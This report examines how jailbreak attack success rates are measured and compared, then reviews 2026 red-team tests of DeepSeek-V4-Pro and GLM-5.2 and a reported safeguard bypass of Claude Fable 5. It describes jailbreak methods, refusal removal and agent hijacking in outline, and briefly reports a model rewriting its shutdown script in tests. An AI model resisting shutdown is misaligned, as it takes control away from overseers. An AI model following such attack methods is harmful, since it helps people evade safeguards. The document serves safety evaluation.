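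Comparing a model's attack success rates across types of harm has a similar flaw, because nobody calibrates how hard the requests are. A model may look more vulnerable on cybercrime than on weapons only because the cybercrime requests were milder.

Two testers using different jailbreak prompts can report very different attack success rates for the same model. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), people rated the responses of four model families to jailbreaks, and the prompt accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than the model did. Changing the attack conditions can also change how models rank. When *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) added jailbreaks to plain requests, attack success rates against Llama models that had looked robust rose at least several-fold, while Claude models held up well.

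### Repeated attempts

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Many testers count a request as a success if any attempt at it works, so their rates depend heavily on *K*.

| Attempts per request | Rate if *p* is 2% | Rate if *p* is 10% |
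|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

Suppose one tester makes 100 attempts per request on a model that each attempt has a 2% chance of breaking, and another makes 10 attempts per request on a model where that chance is 10%. If a request counts as a success when any attempt works, they report attack success rates of 87% and 65%. The first model looks worse, even though each attempt is one-fifth as likely to break it.

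Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. Huang's team generated one response per request for the rival attack but 392 for their own (eight under each of 49 model settings), then used a scoring program to pick the most promising. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures can't establish which attack is better.

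Huang's group had credited its success partly to the settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, and added two higher temperatures. About 20% of individual responses succeeded, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature.

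Raising the temperature changes how successes are spread across requests, which the average does not show. At low temperature, a model gives much the same response every time, so 49 attempts succeed little more often than one. At high temperature, the chance of success per attempt falls for many requests, but fewer requests have a chance of practically zero. A request with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

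They also sent Chu's 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0 and without any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. Different judges scored the two sets of responses, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreaks' success may have come simply from repeated attempts.

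The formula can overestimate the success rate over many attempts because *p* varies from request to request. If every request has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts at each will succeed on 87% of them. If 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, the single-attempt rate is also 2%, but it stays at 2% after 100 attempts. Real models fall in between. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong hijacking attacks got through to that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that when its staff tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula gives nearly 100%.

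*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict the attack success rate for a large number of attempts from a smaller number. The method estimates how the chance of success varies across requests and uses that spread to project the rate. From 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, it predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applied the formula to each request separately, was off by 12.04 points. These predictions require results for each request, which companies seldom publish.

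Even the companies' own safety documents can't be compared directly. VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed about hijacking in 2026. Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in other settings. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, and Google published no hijacking results for Gemini 3. Comparing Anthropic's 100-attempt figure with OpenAI's single score would penalize Anthropic for running a harder test.

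### Errors in judging

Suppose that 10% of attacks on a model truly succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly passes 20% of the failures. In 1,000 attacks, it counts 90 of the 100 real successes and 180 of the 900 failures, so the reported rate is 27%. Two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. In general,

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

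where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly passes.

The judge's mistakes can reverse the order of two models if it is more accurate on one model's responses than on the other's. Attacks succeed 10% of the time on the model in the example, X, and 20% of the time on another model, Y. But Y refuses so plainly that the judge wrongly counts only 5% of the failed attacks on it as successes. Y's reported rate is therefore 22%, lower than X's 27%.

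A larger sample makes this worse, because it reduces sampling error but not the judge's systematic errors. With 100 attacks on each model, the five-point gap is within the range of chance. With 10,000 on each, the gap is more than eight standard errors wide and looks like overwhelming evidence for the wrong order.

Attack success rates for two models may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes on one model, compared with 90% and 30% on the other.

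A 2024 study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for harmful behavior, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, which of two other Claude models looked safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

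*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with existing human labels for 596 responses. The table gives each judge's precision (the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of harmful responses it caught). The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, is the attack success rate each judge would report.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
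|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | | | 45% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models given short instructions that Gao did not tune, so stronger judges would probably do better. HarmBench's classifier came closest to the human labels, with a modest bias towards finding harm.

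Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. That works only if attacks succeed on the tested model about as often as on the models that produced the labeled responses. The classifier wrongly counted about 16% of harmless responses as successful attacks. If attacks on a model truly succeeded 5% of the time, the classifier would report about 20%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 17%.

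A better correction appears in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which in effect solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For model X, this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%, which is correct. But the tester must know the judge's error rates for each model. Using X's error rates for model Y would turn Y's measured 22% into 3%, when the true rate is 20%.

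### When judges are least reliable

Jailbroken responses are harder to judge than ordinary ones because attacks can produce garbled or evasive text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

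These figures overstate how often judges err in an ordinary test. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The figures still show that hard cases are very difficult to judge and that the errors differ between models.

Each repeated attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as harmful. If the errors are independent, after 100 attempts per request the judge will have recorded a success on about 63% of requests. Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in practice. On the smallest model, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They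 recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### When one team tests every model

One team can rank models without using rates from different studies by sending every model the same requests, with the same attacks, number of attempts and judge. Cisco did this with its 50 prompts, and FAR.AI did it in its 2026 comparison. The underlying probabilities are then much easier to compare. Prompts that are too easy still raise every model's rate and add noise, but they are less likely to favor one model.

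A judge's errors also distort comparisons less if its error rates are the same for every model. Models with higher true success rates then get higher reported rates, as long as the judge is more likely to count a successful attack as a success than a failed one. The gaps between models do shrink. If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 20% of failed ones as successes, true rates of 10% and 20% are reported as 27% and 34%.

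Some evidence suggests that the highest and lowest places in a ranking can hold even when the measured rates change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses from six models under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but it was the highest under all 12 wordings. MiniMax M2 was always the lowest or tied for it, while the models in the middle changed places. The wording mattered most on copyright requests, where rates moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points on chemical and biological requests. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Claude models were the most resistant and Mistral's Pixtral models the least in two successive generations.

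Chouldechova and colleagues answer that standardizing the setup is not enough, because the judge's errors can still differ between models. They are right, but their own example suggests the effect is limited. In it, the judge's different error rates for two models add 14 points to one model's reported rate relative to the other's, whatever the true rates are. That can reverse the order of the models if their true rates differ by less than about 23 points. Judging errors of that size couldn't explain a gap like the one between R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Cisco's test, but they could easily explain a gap of five or ten points.

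The same attacks may also be better suited to some models than to others. CAISI tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the best at resisting a standard set of hijacking attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in development. Which of two models does worse can also depend on the attack. Feng and colleagues ran three attacks against a small Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Llama did much worse against an attack program trained on an earlier Llama model, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse against an attack that rewords requests.

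Part of this mismatch is due to chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 small models on the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The same jailbreak worked best on both models in 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs that used the same data and differed only in the random seed. The figure was 67% for pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for later training.

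Averages over many prompts vary much less between training runs. The prompts that most often broke one model were only about 7% less successful against a model from another run on the same data. If larger models behave the same way, variation between runs matters a great deal for a test with a single jailbreak, such as CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models, and much less for a test with hundreds.

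Even when every model gets the same number of attempts, the ranking can depend on that number. Suppose an attack always breaks one model on 10% of requests and never on the others, while each attempt against another model has a 2% chance of success on any request. With one attempt per request, the success rates are 10% and 2%. With 100 attempts, they are 10% and 87%. Feng and colleagues measured a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone with an automated program can try thousands of times, while someone who hides instructions in a single email may get only one chance.

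Testers can fix most of these problems by reporting rates at several numbers of attempts, having people check a sample of each model's responses, and working equally hard to break each model. Readers can seldom fix them afterwards. Without Cisco's number of attempts, for example, nobody can convert R1's 100% into a rate for one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

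## May to July 2026: capability and safeguards reported separately

One team's tests of a single model can produce results that would put that model at either end of a ranking. On 11 May 2026 FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April. Researchers sent the model harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It blocked every direct request but answered almost all of them when the researchers used any one of three simple attacks.

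### DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without an attack

| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | 100% | about 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | Also the system message (a developer's standing instructions) |
| Prefilled response | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | Also the opening of the model's response |

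The quickest attack was also the most successful. Someone had shared it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. It needs only an ordinary user's message, so DeepSeek couldn't stop it by limiting what developers control through the interface, though such limits might stop the other two attacks.

FAR.AI did not publish the number of requests or say who or what judged the answers. The rates hint at 250 requests, because one failure in 250 is 99.6% and one failure in 50 is 98%, the lowest rate in any domain. If there were 250, the 95% lower bound on the public jailbreak's true success rate is 98.8%, so chance in the choice of requests matters little. The judge matters more, because a judge that counted every response without a refusal as a success could have produced the same figures. FAR.AI reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all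 of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which suggests that the answers were competent, but it gave no scores for this.

V4-Pro scored 0% on direct requests and 100% under the public jailbreak, the best and worst possible results, so it would rank among the safest or the least safe models depending on which test was used. The jailbreak result is the better guide to danger, since anyone serious about building a weapon would probably spend 15 minutes looking for a way past a refusal.

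The wording of direct requests also affects how often a model refuses them. V4-Pro or its provider withheld answers to only about a tenth of the questions that Jin and colleagues asked without a jailbreak, and the model refused a minority of the high-risk biology requests in Reflection AI's comparison. FAR.AI's requests were probably more blatant. A model that can recognize obvious malice can refuse all of those and still answer most questions that sound like they come from a student or researcher.

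FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official interface, so a filter may have blocked some of the direct requests. If so, the downloaded model would refuse fewer of them. The attack results are more likely to apply to downloaded copies, because those have no protection that the hosted service lacks. FAR.AI also pointed out that DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek can still update its own service, and it released a new version of the model in August.

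### How far behind V4-Pro was

Ten days before FAR.AI's study, CAISI (2026) published a capability evaluation of the same model that did not test its safeguards. It estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

To get that figure, CAISI used a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark task and the ability of each AI model from the pattern of successes and failures. It then compared V4-Pro's ability with that of earlier American models. The closest match was GPT-5, released eight months before V4-Pro. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on the resulting scale, against 800 for V4-Pro. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

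DeepSeek's own figures put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement with CAISI. V4-Pro scored 97% to Opus 4.6's 92% on a public set of mathematics problems, but 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can't train on a private test, even by accident, so CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth.

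The eight-month figure is an average of five equally weighted domains, one of which is hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tracks hacking separately. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), V4-Pro did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a Claude model five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did worse than another Claude model, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier of hacking. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks.

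### GLM-5.2 and the two kinds of test

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within days, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' worries that the model would make automated hacking cheaper and more accessible. Z.ai had not published its own results on hacking benchmarks or safeguards. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

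The assessment gives capabilities and safeguards separate sections, and the American models ran under different conditions in each.

| Models | Capability tests | Safeguard and hijacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| American, closed weights | Refusal training on, providers' filters off | Refusal training on, providers' filters on |
| Chinese, open weights | Refusal training on, no filters | Refusal training on, no filters |

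In the first set of tests, CAISI turned off the American models' filters so that blocked requests would not look like a lack of ability. In both sets, it ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers, and it warned that results might differ on Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own interfaces.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

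The table gives scores on two hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker wants, and the score is the share reached across all the flaws. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and the score is the share solved.

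| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

GLM-5.2 is last of the four models on both benchmarks. The gaps on ExploitBench are far too large to be chance, but on the puzzles it trails Opus 4.8 by only about two standard errors. Mythos Preview leads ExploitBench by 16.5 points, while GPT-5.5 leads the puzzles by 4.9 points, though that lead could easily be chance.

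Small gaps on ExploitBench are less reliable than CAISI's margins of error, about one point either way, suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July about a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. The assessment that CAISI had completed two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%, and the later one does not explain the change. This 2.6-point difference is as large as GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8.

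An average over milestones also doesn't show how serious the exploits are. Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but it didn't reach the last stage, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored lower than Kimi K3, so it probably reached that stage rarely, if ever.

Other testers placed GLM-5.2 in about the same range. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found its hacking ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. It often completed the early steps of a long attack and then failed to continue. AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated network.

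These are estimates of what each model does with its refusal training intact. CAISI removed the filters on the American models but tested no version of any model without refusals. If a closed model declined part of an exploit task, its score would be too low. This may be a problem for Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, so refusals are unlikely to have lowered its CAISI score.

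### What GLM-5.2 refused

To test cyber safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, such as developing attack tools or evading common defenses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported results for the most effective one, whereas its 2025 comparison had used a single common jailbreak. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests.

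This is a much better result than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had in 2025, when it answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. But the test used only 30 requests, so each one moves the rate by 3.3 points. Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can also raise the measured rate by luck. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another, but it describes no such step for the cyber requests.

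GLM-5.2 behaved differently when CAISI gave it actual hacking work, and never refused in 10 ExploitBench tasks. For each task, CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before the model or a filter stopped the work. With only 10 tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%, but SaferAI got the same result on its own tasks, and the UK institute reported that safeguards largely did not interfere with its tests.

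CAISI attributes these results to safeguards that depend on overtly malicious wording. Unlike the exploit tasks, the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose. Defenders also do exploit work to find out how serious a flaw is, so there is a good reason for a model to help with it. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. But GLM-5.2's refusals on the first test are weak protection against a criminal who knows enough to describe the job neutrally.

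GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It fully answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, with or without a jailbreak, and in more detail. It answered them less often than the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

GLM-5.2's best result was on agent hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. That caution is reasonable because the second test covered one malicious task delivered by one route.

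### Why the safeguard figures are a lower bound

CAISI calls its safeguard results for open-weight models a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. Its testers only sent prompts, but someone with the weights can also edit the model to remove its refusals. If the edited model turns out worse, that person can go back to prompting the original, so having the weights can't leave an attacker with less help than CAISI measured.

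The bound may be very loose. GLM-5.2 refused enough malicious cyber requests to put its compliance rate near the bottom of the scale, but Hadley's two models with their refusals removed complied with almost all harmful requests. The low rate is therefore nearly irrelevant for a determined attacker who can run GLM-5.2. It is more informative about someone who uses an unmodified copy that another person has set up.

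Public jailbreaks are only a sample of the prompts an attacker could try, so even an attacker without the weights might do better than CAISI's figure. This applies to the closed models as well. But a language model graded the answers, and if it wrongly counted harmless answers as compliance, the measured rate could be higher than the true one and so not a lower bound.

The capability scores are lower bounds too. CAISI did not give GLM-5.2 the kind of extra hacking training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss when it looked for the worst case. The UK institute also made no special effort to improve the models' performance, and said it had probably slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do.

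### Why CAISI measured detail as well

A model can comply with a jailbreak and still give a useless answer, so CAISI scored each response in two ways. It used a grading model to check whether the response fully complied, and a rubric for each question to measure the share of relevant keywords the response contained.

A hypothetical example shows how compliance and detail can diverge. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests, and those answers contain half of the relevant keywords, for an average of 10% over all requests. A jailbreak then raises the share of requests answered to 60% but lowers the share of keywords in each answer from half to a tenth, so the average falls to 6%. The jailbreak has tripled the danger as measured by compliance, but made the model less useful to an attacker as measured by detail.

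GLM-5.2's answers tended to lose detail under the best public jailbreaks. If CAISI had published only how often the model complied, readers might have assumed that every successful jailbreak produced real help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have a worse weakness, since FAR.AI found that it kept nearly all its ability under attack. The two measurements differ, though, because CAISI looked for keywords in answers to harmful requests, while FAR.AI measured ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

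The detail score is based on keywords, so it is a crude measure of how much an answer helps. An answer that names every relevant chemical scores well even if it gets the procedure wrong, while a correct answer in unusual words scores badly. The score is most useful for identifying answers that comply with the request but contain little substance.

### Should open models run without filters?

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran closed models with their filters on and open models without filters. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis does the same in its public ranking. This approach is well justified but has a serious drawback.

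The justification is that this matches the conditions an attacker would face. Someone who wants to misuse Opus 4.8 has to go through Anthropic's service or a partner's, where Anthropic's filters apply, but they can download GLM-5.2 and run it without a filter. Testing GLM-5.2 behind Z.ai's filter would measure a safeguard that attackers can avoid. It is also fair to count this against the model, since Z.ai chose to publish the weights.

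In November 2026 the safety organization Concordia AI tested the August version of V4-Pro with and without guardrails around the model (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Jailbreaks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would let people shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results because the model often showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say in the findings.

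The same figures support the case against the rule. If guardrails can change one model's score by 47 points, a comparison of a filtered model with an unfiltered one can't show which has the better refusal training. GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did. Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their models to refuse more of them, or their filters may have blocked questions that the models would otherwise have answered as freely as GLM-5.2. CAISI could probably have found out by putting the same questions to the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used for the capability tests.

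The problem is worse because every open-weight model in these tests was Chinese and every closed one was American. CAISI reports its biology result as a difference between Chinese and American models, but the filters alone could have produced it. In 2025 CAISI had included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, which made it possible to separate the effects of openness and nationality a little. In Reflection AI's later comparison, which covered only open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused far more high-risk biology requests than DeepSeek V4 Pro did, so refusal training probably does differ, at least between those two developers.

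A policy based on such tests has to specify whether a model's safeguards count. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes common standards that any model would have to pass, whether "open-weight or closed, American or foreign". It concludes that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing. But a closed model that passes only with its filters on would presumably fail if someone stole and published its weights.

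The rule also doesn't fit many legitimate users. A hospital or bank that runs GLM-5.2 can add its own filter, and people who use Z.ai's app get whatever protection Z.ai provides. Results from tests without filters overstate the risk for these users. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro with its guardrails on was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

The result understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can avoid the filters and remove the model's refusals, because CAISI took away only the filters. A consistent worst-case test would remove both, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 would then answer nearly everything, and the tester would only need to measure how good the answers were.

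Which model is more dangerous for hacking depends on how well the American models' safeguards hold. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." GLM-5.2 worked on every exploit task and scored 21.4. If GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked 47% of its exploit work, it would give an attacker about as much help as GLM-5.2, and if they blocked more, GLM-5.2 would be more useful. The break-even point for Mythos Preview is 63%. Both percentages assume that safeguards block easy and hard tasks equally often. CAISI reported no safeguard results for Mythos Preview, the strongest model on ExploitBench.

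Chinese developers have since moved towards the same rule. In August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that treats its hosted service and its open weights as separate releases. Every model intended for open release must be tested without the service's guardrails, according to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights, and that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing full safety analyses of its most capable models. Both accounts describe tests without the external guardrails, but neither mentions a test with the model's own refusals removed.

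## June 2026: Claude Fable 5 is withdrawn after a reported jailbreak

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models because of a reported jailbreak. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been public for three days. The government published no attack success rate and no comparison with other models, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale.

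### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that blocked many requests related to hacking.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met with White House officials shortly afterwards, and President Trump approved the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal.

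Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter that followed at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

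On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

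### The government's evidence

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The public has had to rely mostly on officials' remarks. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained about how Anthropic had responded to the problem.

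Two other claims would matter more if officials had backed them up. According to AI Catalog, an aggregator that cites Tom's Hardware, the White House adviser David Sacks said that a Chinese group had accessed Fable 5 and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. Access alone would not show that the group got past the safeguards. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarizes a WIRED report in which officials said that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable Fable 5's guardrails, and that they worried about chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

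If the agency could do that reliably, its finding would be far more serious than Amazon's. But officials do not appear to have disclosed what the model then did, how often the methods worked, or whether they also worked on other companies' models. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company does not share details of its security discussions with governments.

### Amazon's test and Anthropic's reply

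The best public description of Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026), she says she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

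Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. By Moussouris's account, which Willison also quotes, the researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. She called this "the model working as intended". According to Fortune (2026), she accepted that the bypass was easy but thought that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

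Her description makes the finding sound almost trivial, but Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5 should block, which includes exploit development as a high-risk use, so by that list the safeguards failed at least once.

Anthropic's main defense was that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

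Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it did not publish its prompts or the number of attempts. Without those details, "could" might mean reliably or only occasionally. If Fable 5 finds a flaw nine times in ten and a weaker model finds it once in ten, both can find it given enough tries. But someone using the weaker model would have to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones, which takes skill that an amateur attacker may not have.

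The flaws were also too easy to show how dangerous the bypass was. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, the test can't show whether the same bypass would have let Fable 5 find flaws that no weaker model can. That is the dangerous possibility, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. This is true of the reported outputs, but the technique might still expose them in other cases, because a request to repair code with a subtle flaw may look much like a request to repair code with an obvious one.

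### Independent checks and dissent

Moussouris supports Anthropic's reading of the report, but she didn't claim to have rerun the comparison between models. CyberScoop found other security experts who disagreed with the government because nobody had shown that the bypass gave access to dangerous new capabilities.

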